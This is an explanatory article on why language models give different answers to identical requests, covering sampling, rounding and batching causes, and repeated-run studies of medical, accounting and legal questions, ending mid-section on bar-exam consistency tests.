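# Run-to-run variation in language models and professionals' expectation of repeatable software

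## Repeatable software and language models: the background

Auditors, lawyers and clinicians have worked for decades with software that returns the same result for the same data. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in response to a written request and can answer the same request differently the second time. Sometimes the second answer differs by only a word, but sometimes it recommends the opposite of the first, and a person who asked only once cannot know this.

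A medical study describes an invented 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. She also has high blood pressure and diabetes, and has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. Doctors estimate the stroke risk of patients with atrial fibrillation using a points score called CHA2DS2-VASc. She gets two points for the attack and one each for blood pressure, diabetes, her age band and her sex, so every clinician who enters the same facts gets a total of 6. A European revision published in 2024 drops the point for sex, and everyone who applies the new rule gets 5.

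In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six AI systems whether a hospital patient should restart her blood thinner before going home. Doctors had sealed her bleeding ulcer, and on the second day she felt better and wanted to leave. Each system was asked five times, in a fresh session each time. OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 3 each advised against restarting in three runs and in favour in two. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each advised restarting in four runs and not restarting in one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always advised against restarting, while OpenEvidence, a specialist medical system, always advised restarting.

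The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a points score is arithmetic, whereas restarting a blood thinner calls for judgement, and Landon and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which doctors differ. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, made a fairer comparison using the TIMI score, which adds one point for each of seven yes-or-no facts about a patient with chest pain. They gave ChatGPT those seven facts for 10,000 simulated patients, in five separate sessions, and asked for a risk score and the weight it gave each fact. A TIMI calculator uses the same weights every time, whereas ChatGPT produced a different set in each session. Recent aspirin use, worth one point in TIMI, counted for 0.70 in one session, 0.35 in three others and minus 0.35 in the fifth. ChatGPT's score also differed from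 TIMI's in 45% of cases, but that figure measures disagreement with the fixed rule, not variation between sessions. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones may well do better.

### Why reviewers rely on repeatability

The older tools are mostly rule-based software, which applies fixed, written rules. An auditor, for example, might load a client's ledger into data-analysis software and search for every payment that the same employee both entered and approved. US regulators call such work "technology-assisted analysis", which a Federal Register notice (2024) describes as analysing electronic information with technology-based tools. Lawyers search databases of judgments and collections of documents by term and date. Clinicians use risk calculators, and programs that warn when two drugs interact.

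Redoing work is a recognised way to check it in auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, lists two versions of this in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic, and reperformance means independently carrying out a procedure or control that the company's own staff originally performed. Both definitions concern the client's work, but an audit firm can check its own work the same way. A manager who doubts a junior's list of suspicious payments can run the same test on the same file and compare the two lists.

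That comparison is useful because the manager can find the cause of a mismatch, such as a different file, a different threshold or a dropped row. Older tools do change, as when legal databases add judgments or vendors revise their drug warnings. But between updates the same query returns the same list, so a reviewer who gets a different one learns something about how a colleague worked.

That inference fails with a language model. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) opens with a partner who asks two associates to research independently whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. Each puts the question to the firm's AI tool, and their memos reach opposite conclusions. The partner cannot conclude that either associate did anything wrong. Two matching memos would not prove much either, since a third query might have produced the opposite answer. The Center for Audit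 Quality, an American audit-industry body, warned its members early on about the same difficulty. Its publication *The Age of Generative AI* (2024) describes the probabilistic nature of these systems as a key difference from the technologies auditors had met before, and cautions that the same input may not reproduce the same information.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* that the model predicts each token from the preceding text, based on statistical likelihood rather than factual correctness. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the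 computation with the longer text.

The formula has one adjustable part, the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write it as follows, with *y* for a token's score, *T* for the temperature and *N* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

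Suppose the next token must be "No" or "Yes", with invented scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "No" has a probability of 73% and "Yes" 27%. The probability of "No" rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

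So at a temperature of 1, about one user in four would read "Yes", and that user would see no sign of how close the probabilities had been. The model then bases every later token partly on that "Yes", so it will probably go on to give reasons for yes. Bassan and colleagues point out that a single word partway through an answer can also steer the words after it towards a materially different meaning.

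A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. By the formula, a model at temperature zero should be deterministic, but in practice it often is not. Atil and colleagues set five models to zero and still got differing answers, largely because of how providers' computers process requests. Many users cannot set the temperature at all. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not allow it, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, and the main providers' ordinary chat pages do not show the setting. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) advise other researchers to treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. The output a professional receives can also fairly be described as one draw.

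### Same wording, same meaning, same conclusion

A run is one submission of a request to a model, together with the answer the model returns. Run-to-run variation means differences between answers when the request, model and settings are unchanged. The amount of variation a test finds depends on what the testers count as a difference.

When a language model is asked several times whether a contract clause is enforceable, its answers can differ in wording, meaning or conclusion. If one run returns "No" and another "Unenforceable", the wording differs but the meaning is the same, as National Law Review notes of this pair. If one run returns "No, because the restriction lasts too long" and another "No, because the employee received nothing in exchange", the conclusion is the same but the meaning differs, which would matter to a lawyer who has to defend the advice. If a further run returns "Yes",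 the conclusion has changed too. Answers with identical wording have the same meaning, and answers with the same meaning reach the same conclusion, but the reverse isn't always true.

A model can look highly consistent or completely inconsistent depending on how agreement is measured. Atil and colleagues ran multiple-choice questions ten times each and checked whether all ten texts matched character for character and whether all ten picked the same option. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it never produced the same text in all ten. A human reader would hardly notice the changes in wording, although Atil and colleagues add that they might cause errors in a program that has to extract the answer from the text. For professional work, the conclusion usually matters most and the reasons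 next. A report that a model is "60% consistent" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of agreement the testers counted.

### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is how often repeated runs agree, while accuracy is how often the answer is right. The table shows how the two can differ, using the example of a model that receives the same question ten times about a patient whose minor complaint needs only self-care.

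| | Usually right | Usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs agree | Self-care in all 10 runs | See a doctor in all 10 runs |
| Runs differ | Self-care in 8 runs, see a doctor in 2 | Self-care in 2 runs, see a doctor in 8 |

A language model can answer more consistently than another and still be less accurate on some questions. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models 45 real cases from an online forum, ten times each, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Two physicians had determined the correct answers. On every case, GPT-4.5-preview was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. It was wrong on all 13 self-care cases, recommending medical care every time. Another model, o4-mini-high, gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 20 of the 45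 cases, but it correctly advised self-care in 63 of its 130 runs on those same 13 cases. Someone who checked GPT-4.5-preview's advice on one of these minor complaints by repeating the question would have received the same wrong recommendation each time.

Ignoring consistency can also distort a measurement of accuracy. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, took 107 real cancer cases that specialists at a Korean hospital had discussed together, and asked four models for a type of treatment, four times per case. On first answers GPT-4o matched the specialists most often, in 72.9% of cases, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 67.3%. Averaged over the four rounds, the order reversed: 72.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the least steady of the four, with later answers that departed from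 its first in 30.2% of cases on average, against 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. A study that asked once would have put the least steady model at the top. (The specialists' decision is a benchmark here and not a certainty, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge.)

Averages can also hide differences between runs. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a test involving knee-replacement patients, three runs earned similar overall scores on one task, but 3% to 5% of the 408 individual classifications differed from one run to another.

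Consistency and accuracy are still related. Atil and colleagues found that, when the request included a few worked examples, models tended to give more consistent answers on the tasks where they were more accurate. So consistency is probably some evidence of correctness. For questions on which good doctors disagree, like the one about the blood thinner, there may be no accepted right answer, in which case a tester can measure consistency but not accuracy.

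### Rewording, updates and hidden changes

A model may answer differently because someone rephrased the question, which can look much like run-to-run variation. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could produce wildly different conclusions. This sensitivity to input is a problem for lawyers, but it is distinct from run-to-run variation because even a deterministic program can have it.

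A model may also answer differently because the provider has replaced or adjusted it, often without telling anyone. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* reports a study in which researchers submitted each case once, in February 2026. When revising the paper, they decided against repeating the queries because, after several months, a different answer might reflect a changed model rather than chance.

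Providers place instructions ahead of whatever the user types, and these may include the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the model it tested returned identical outputs across runs when that date was held fixed. The paper argues that language models are, strictly speaking, deterministic functions, and that "non-reproducibility" might be a better name for what users experience. On this view, a lawyer who types the same words on Monday and Tuesday may not have submitted the same request. The model can also change without the user's knowledge. Jo and colleagues note that ChatGPT's public page sent each GPT-5.2 query to one of two variants, and the user could neither see nor control which.

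Tests through public chat pages, such as those of Landon and of Jo, therefore measure what a clinician would see, which may include hidden changes as well as run-to-run variation. A user cannot tell these apart. Tests that fix the model version and settings come closer to isolating run-to-run variation.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of this subject tend to treat three claims as one. The easiest to test is that outputs vary, which can be checked by submitting the same request many times and counting how many outputs differ. The results above already establish that this happens, but not how often, on which tasks, or whether the conclusion changes or only the wording.

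Another claim is that professionals expect outputs not to vary. Testing this requires asking or observing professionals, because counting a model's answers cannot show what people expect. National Law Review states the supposed intuition as "AI is software, and software is deterministic", and Jo and colleagues write that clinicians expect similar conclusions from the same clinical information. Both statements are plausible, but they come from people who were testing models, not surveying users.

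The boldest claim is that professionals miss the variation because they expect repeatable software. Landon and colleagues come close to it when they warn that clinicians who treat a model as a "deterministic calculator" may be "lulled into false certainty", though their study observed no clinicians at work. To support the claim, an experiment would have to compare people who hold this expectation with people who don't, and find that the first group overlooks more variation. Professionals might instead miss it because they are short of time, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The simplest explanation is that anyone who asks once sees only one answer, and even a doctor who knows that a second run might differ may ask only once.

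## Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation between runs is by design, because the software that runs a model picks each token partly by chance. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but some variation usually remains because of how computers round numbers and how providers group their customers' requests. Products such as chat apps and legal research tools add further causes that the user cannot see or switch off.

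### Chance in the choice of tokens

Suppose a model has written "The clause is" and must choose between the tokens "valid", "void" and "unclear", which have invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula divides each score by the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides each power by their total. At a temperature of 1, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is 11.11. The last column of the table shows how often two runs would choose the same token. This is the sum of the squares of the three probabilities, since two runs agree if both choose "valid", both "void" or both "unclear".

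| Temperature | "valid" | "void" | "unclear" | Two runs choose the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

The three words keep the same order of likelihood at every temperature, with "valid" first. The temperature only changes how often the model picks another word. Even so, at a temperature of 1, two lawyers who ask this question would get the same word only about half the time.

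Long answers contain hundreds of these choices. If two runs had a 99% chance of matching at each token, a 300-token answer would be identical only about 5% of the time. Most differences would be harmless changes of wording, but a few tokens, like the one after "The clause is", determine the conclusion.

Two other settings reduce the randomness without removing it. Top-k restricts the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the software would drop "unclear", because the other two words account for 91%, and the probability of "valid" would rise to 73%. Another setting, the seed, is the starting number for the formula that generates the random numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence, so even random choices can in principle be repeated.

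Developers have reasons to keep some randomness in a model's output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that always chose the most likely token tended to produce dull, repetitive text. It also cites large gains on mathematics problems when researchers had a model reason through each problem several times and took the most common answer.

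### Rounding and the order of addition

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Computing the scores involves adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example of how the order of arithmetic can change a computer's result. If a computer adds 10<sup>20</sup> to 0.1 and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, because its number format keeps only about 16 significant digits and the 0.1 is lost in the addition. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The post also describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, which produced 102 different totals,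 although the true total is zero.

Language models usually run on less precise numbers than these, because numbers with fewer digits take less memory and time to process. One common format, BF16, stores each number in 16 binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 stores the same number to within about 0.00000004.

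Rounding errors make two runs differ only when the order of addition changes, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time. Yuan and colleagues attribute the change in order to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, which do many additions at once and may combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it as incomplete. The company multiplied the same two large tables of random numbers a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. GPUs can combine results in the order they finish, but the company says producing a model's next token does not require this.

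### How other people's requests change an answer

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order in which the numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. A provider's server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and then adds their subtotals.

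Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working in order gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and the next two fours vanish in the same way. Two cores working on two numbers each get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008, and the computer rounds that to 1010. (The exact total is 1012.)

The server is deterministic in a narrow sense, since the same complete set of requests would produce the same outputs. But each customer controls only one request in the set and can't predict how the others will affect the answer. Thinking Machines Lab expects the same problem on processors other than GPUs. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, accepted this explanation and built on it, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

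The resulting differences in the scores are mostly tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report an example from two runs at temperature zero. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. From that point, the two runs were continuing different texts, and no mechanism makes them converge again.

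Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model that anyone can download and run, at temperature zero. The model returned 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on how they gave Feynman's birthplace: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

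Both versions are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment compared the exact wording of answers to one open-ended request, so it does not show how often a conclusion would change. After the company rewrote the relevant parts of the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which supports the diagnosis.

The fix makes the server slower. On a separate test of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved component took 42, or about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab had not seriously tried to speed up its code, so these figures are probably near the upper limit of the slowdown. Joshi and colleagues note that later deterministic systems, including SGLang's, have reduced the slowdown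 but still run noticeably slower.

### More precise numbers

Another remedy is to leave the order of addition uncontrolled but make the rounding errors too small to matter. Yuan and colleagues tested this on four fairly small models, using math and programming problems. They ran each model at temperature zero on 12 machine setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Customers of a hosted model normally cannot choose any of these.

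On 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of one model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 setups when the model ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format. In FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2% did. It was a "reasoning" model, which writes out long working before it answers, and such models were the least stable. Long working gives small rounding errors more chances to change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

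The effect on accuracy was much smaller than one might expect from the 90% figure. Across the setups, that model's score on the 500 problems had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On a harder test with only 30 problems, the standard deviation was about 9 points, or fewer than three problems. A score can also stay stable while individual answers change, because an answer that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right.

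Running a model entirely in FP32 doubles the memory and time it needs, which few providers would accept. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

A shortcut that takes less computation works only when a machine handles few requests at once. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of the same model in two 16-bit formats, and recomputed only the final step in FP32 whenever the two leading tokens were close. On one type of GPU, this raised exact agreement between the formats by 22 to 36 percentage points and added only about 4% to the response time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, and a popular commercial service presumably uses batches at least that large.

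### How much hosted models varied at temperature zero

Before anyone had published the batch explanation, Atil and colleagues measured run-to-run variation as a customer would see it, through services they did not control. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks, including school-level European history, college mathematics and professional accounting. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran every task ten times with worked examples in the request and ten times without.

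On some tasks, a model's best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than its worst. A buyer who compared two models on one run each could easily have picked the wrong one.

The table gives the results for the 282 accounting questions, with worked examples included in the request. It shows the two kinds of agreement, which the paper calls "total agreement rates", along with the share of questions that a model got right in at least one run and the share it got right in every run.

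| Model | Same option in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Right in at least one run | Right in every run | Median accuracy of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.1% | 76.6% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 4.6% | 89.0% | 57.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.0% | 52.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.5% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23.4% | 0.7% | 67.0% | 13.1% | 39.0% |

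GPT-4o was the most accurate model on these questions, yet it changed its chosen option at least once on a third of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed far less often and was wrong about half the time. So although accuracy and consistency tended to rise together across the tasks that included worked examples, someone who chose a model for accounting on consistency alone would have chosen badly. (Whether smaller models are steadier in general is a matter for the tests on finance tasks.)

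The paper's most dramatic figure is a gap of about 70 points between best and worst possible performance, for Mixtral on college mathematics. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 3% correctly in all ten. These percentages combine results across runs. No single run scored 3%, and the median run scored 31.5%.

Longer outputs tended to agree less across runs, which fits the idea that each extra token is another chance to diverge. In an example from Microsoft's developer documentation, repeated runs of a short story also drift further apart as the story goes on. Atil and colleagues suggest capping answer length to reduce variation.

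The researchers could only guess at the cause because they had no access to the providers' machines. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the techniques that providers use to serve many customers quickly, its results were deterministic. The results from a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained further on their own data also varied less than those from the ordinary version, perhaps because no other customers were sharing it. Both findings fit Thinking Machines Lab's later account.

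Variation also builds up when a product chains several model calls. Atil and colleagues calculate that if four steps are each 95% stable and their errors are independent, all four will be stable only 81% of the time.

All five models are now old. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which models had to remove names, dates and other identifying details from 100 notes about children with cancer. The test was scored with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses an identifier and when it removes something it should have left. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero scored 0.918 over five trials, varying by only about 0.001.

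That is far steadier than the older models' accuracy scores would suggest, though the comparison is loose. Marking identifiers in a text leaves less room for judgement than an accounting problem, and the score averages over more than 5,000 identifiers, so the model could have removed some in one trial and left them in another without much effect on the score. As before, chaining calls increased the variation. On a subset of ten notes, a single request varied by about 0.002 over five trials, while a pipeline in which several model calls checked one another had a standard deviation of 0.018. Four of the pipeline's five trials also scored below the single request's average.

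### What the user of a finished product cannot control

Most of the newest commercial models no longer let researchers set the temperature to zero, a setting some relied on for repeatable answers. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. The company adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

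OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also rejects a temperature setting, as GPT-5 did, according to the vendor EvoLink. EvoLink says the model also rejects top-p and requests to see the probabilities of individual tokens. Without those probabilities, a developer cannot check how much more probable a decisive word was than the alternatives.

Setting a seed does not guarantee identical answers either. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide explains how to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by repeating the same seed and settings. Each response also carries a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI warns that this configuration may change a few times a year, and that answers can occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, developers report that OpenAI's newer interface has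 no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated, meaning due for removal.

The main control developers now get is "effort", which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI offers levels from low to max for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn reasoning off in that model, and the default level is medium, down from high in the previous model. Effort affects quality, speed and cost, but it does not make answers repeatable. More reasoning might increase variation because the model generates more tokens, or reduce it if different lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion.

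An auditor or a doctor usually sees none of these settings, because the company that built the product chose them. Even that company may be wrong about which settings are in effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores any temperature sent for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, so a developer could believe that a product runs at temperature zero when it does not. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, users of the programming tool Cursor found that requests were failing because Cursor was sending a temperature that they had not chosen and that the model no longer accepted.

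The request can also change even when the user types the same words. A research tool that searches the web or a database of judgments adds what it finds to the user's question before the model answers. If the search returns a new judgment, or the same judgments in a different order, the model receives a different request. The answer may also come from a different model, because an application can be set up to send a request to a second model when the first one's safety filter declines it, as Anthropic recommends for Opus 5.5.

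Developers can sometimes avoid unannounced model updates by requesting a fixed version, which is one reason professional procedures include version control. People who use an ordinary chat page rarely have that option.

### What deterministic serving would and would not fix

Deterministic serving means running a model so that the same request, with the same settings, always returns the same text. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can do this with software such as SGLang. Anthropic and OpenAI do not guarantee it to their customers.

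Repeatable answers would mainly help professionals by letting them check results as they already can with older software. The partner whose two associates came back with opposite memos would know that they had used different wording, documents, settings or versions, and could find out which. Developers could also reproduce a reported fault and check whether they had fixed it.

Making a model's answers repeatable would not make them more accurate. A model that wrongly sends every patient with a minor complaint to a doctor would keep doing so. A small change in the question's wording, a new search result, a new model or new hardware could still change the conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab notes that multiplying two tables of numbers, which gives the same result every time on one machine, may give a different result on another GPU or with another version of the software.

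Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of identical outputs. They argue that a language model produces a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a system that always returns one of them hides the rest. In the invented example of the contract clause, a deterministic system at temperature zero would answer "valid" every time. A lawyer who repeated the question ten times as a check would get ten identical answers and never learn that the model had assigned another word a probability of one in three. They consider variation useful information about the model's uncertainty. They would prefer that providers keep the proportions of different answers stable, and the meaning stable where it matters, rather than force every run to match exactly.

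A test of 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, supports this. It used questions rewritten without changing the correct answers, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. The test compared taking a single answer at temperature zero with taking the most common of ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. Claude kept 79% to 82% of its accuracy with the single answer and 85% to 91% with the most common of ten, and the other models mostly showed the same pattern.

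But this test compares one answer with a vote among ten, so the advantage may come from the voting and not from the lack of determinism. The objection applies to always choosing the most likely token, which hides the alternatives, but not to adding numbers in a fixed order, which only removes rounding differences. A server that adds in a fixed order could still run at a temperature of 1 with ten different seeds, show the user ten different answers, and reproduce any of them later from its seed.

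Joshi and colleagues also worry about safety testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer only rarely, testers who see one fixed answer per question will probably miss it. That is a good reason not to test a product at temperature zero if it will run at a higher temperature. The concern is weaker if the product will also run at zero, since users would not see the rare answer by chance either, although a slightly different question might still produce it.

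The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "deterministic inference kills" in the paper's title suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is essential for finding faults and for testing whether an update has broken something. An auditor who must later show how a conclusion was reached has a similar need. With most hosted models, the auditor can repeat the question and see some of the variation in the answers, but cannot reliably reproduce the one on file.

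## Repeated-run tests on legal questions

Several research teams have asked the same model the same legal question many times and counted how often the answer changed. Recent models usually gave the same answer when they only had to pick a label or a multiple-choice option. When asked to weigh two sides' arguments and name a winner, one model switched sides at least once on half the questions. The percentages are hard to compare across studies because some studies count the questions on which any run differed, while others count how many runs agreed.

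### Appeals that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, started from 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals. Three judges usually hear each appeal, and the researchers chose only cases in which one dissented. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. They told it to argue both sides equally strongly, to give no hint of who had won, and to change the names, since the models being tested had almost certainly seen the published opinions during training.

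GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 answered each question 20 times at temperature zero, reasoning step by step before naming the party that should win. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party.

| Model | Questions on which the model was unstable | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
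| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

This definition is strict, because a 19-to-1 split counts the same as a 10-to-10 split. GPT-4o's and Gemini's runs were nearly unanimous on a disproportionate number of questions. If a model names one party 95% of the time, two lawyers who each ask once will get opposite answers about 10% of the time. Even on an evenly split question, the lawyers would disagree only half the time. So two lawyers using GPT-4o would disagree on at most about a fifth of these questions, not 43%.

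Twenty runs can also miss some instability. A model that names the other party once in 20 runs on average has a 36% chance of giving 20 matching answers, so a longer test would probably have found more unstable questions.

The researchers also gave 50 of the questions to o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1. It was unstable on 14 (28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points). GPT-4o was less stable even at temperature zero, so o1's long reasoning may have partly offset the randomness in its choice of tokens, although 50 questions is a small sample.

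Claude 3.5 named the same party in all 20 runs on almost 90% of the questions, but it agreed with the court barely more than half the time. Agreement with the court is a harsh test of accuracy, since the judges themselves disagreed and had the full record. Even so, a lawyer could not have treated Claude's consistency as a sign that it had predicted the court's decision.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. One question depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. Answers disagreed on whether the limit met this standard, so some upheld it and others struck it down. A lawyer who checked any one of these answers for legal errors would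 therefore have found nothing to suggest that another run might reach the opposite conclusion.

Neither this experiment nor the other model tests described below measured lawyers' decisions or harm to clients. Some lawyers would read a model's answer as one side's argument and form their own view, in which case a different answer might have changed nothing. Others might pass the conclusion on to a client.

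### The study of 12,000 runs

The National Law Review article that opens with two associates' opposite memos also describes a larger experiment by its author. The author is very probably Or Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab at the University of Miami, according to the National Law Review profile page *Or Cohen-Sasson*. The full study is probably *Stochastic Justice: Legal Inconsistency by Human and AI* (2025). Kristina Niedringhaus recommends it to readers interested in inconsistency, writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

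The experiment ran each task 1,000 times on each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4), with settings chosen to make their answers as consistent as possible. It compared the meaning of the answers rather than their wording. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Kind of task | Consistency on complex tasks | Consistency on simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam | 97–100% | 97–100% |
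| Analysis: applying legal principles to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research: finding and citing relevant authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

An answer counted as consistent only if both its reasoning and its outcome matched, so the percentages are lower than they would be if only outcomes were counted. Sonnet 4 did best on complex tasks, at 57%, but some of the other 43% of its answers may have reached the same outcome through different reasoning. The article gives no separate figure for outcomes on complex tasks. On the simpler tasks, it reports that Opus 4, which did best, still produced conflicting conclusions about once in fifteen attempts.

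In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, GPT-4o was stable on 57% of the appeal cases, meaning that all 20 runs named the same party, even if their reasons differed. The match with Sonnet 4's 57% is a coincidence, as that figure measures how far the runs agreed within a few tasks, including in their reasons.

The simpler tasks had fewer and shorter parts, so complex tasks may be less consistent partly because each added part is another chance for the answer to vary, as with chained model calls. If a model answers each of five parts consistently 90% of the time, and the parts vary independently, all five will be consistent only 59% of the time. The article recommends breaking long requests into short ones, which should make each answer more consistent, but a memo assembled from five such answers could vary as much as before.

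Question length seems to matter less. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, which used questions of 439 to 963 words, length had no detectable effect on the stability of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, but Gemini 1.5 was slightly less stable on longer questions.

The research scores are probably also very low because a research task has many acceptable answers. Two good memos on the same point can cite different cases, and a test that requires matching authorities would mark them as inconsistent. A lawyer might not mind the difference unless one memo missed the controlling case.

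Despite its 12,000 runs, the study probably covered few tasks. At 1,000 runs per task, four models could perform only three tasks each. The percentages may be precise for those tasks but a poor guide to others. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only 20 runs per question but tested 500 questions, so their results are a better guide to how much stability differs from one case to another.

### Two ways to misread a consistency score

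The near-perfect scores on knowledge questions seem to conflict with an earlier test. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, part of the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states. They submitted each question twelve times over 30 days and reported low consistency, even from models that were often right.

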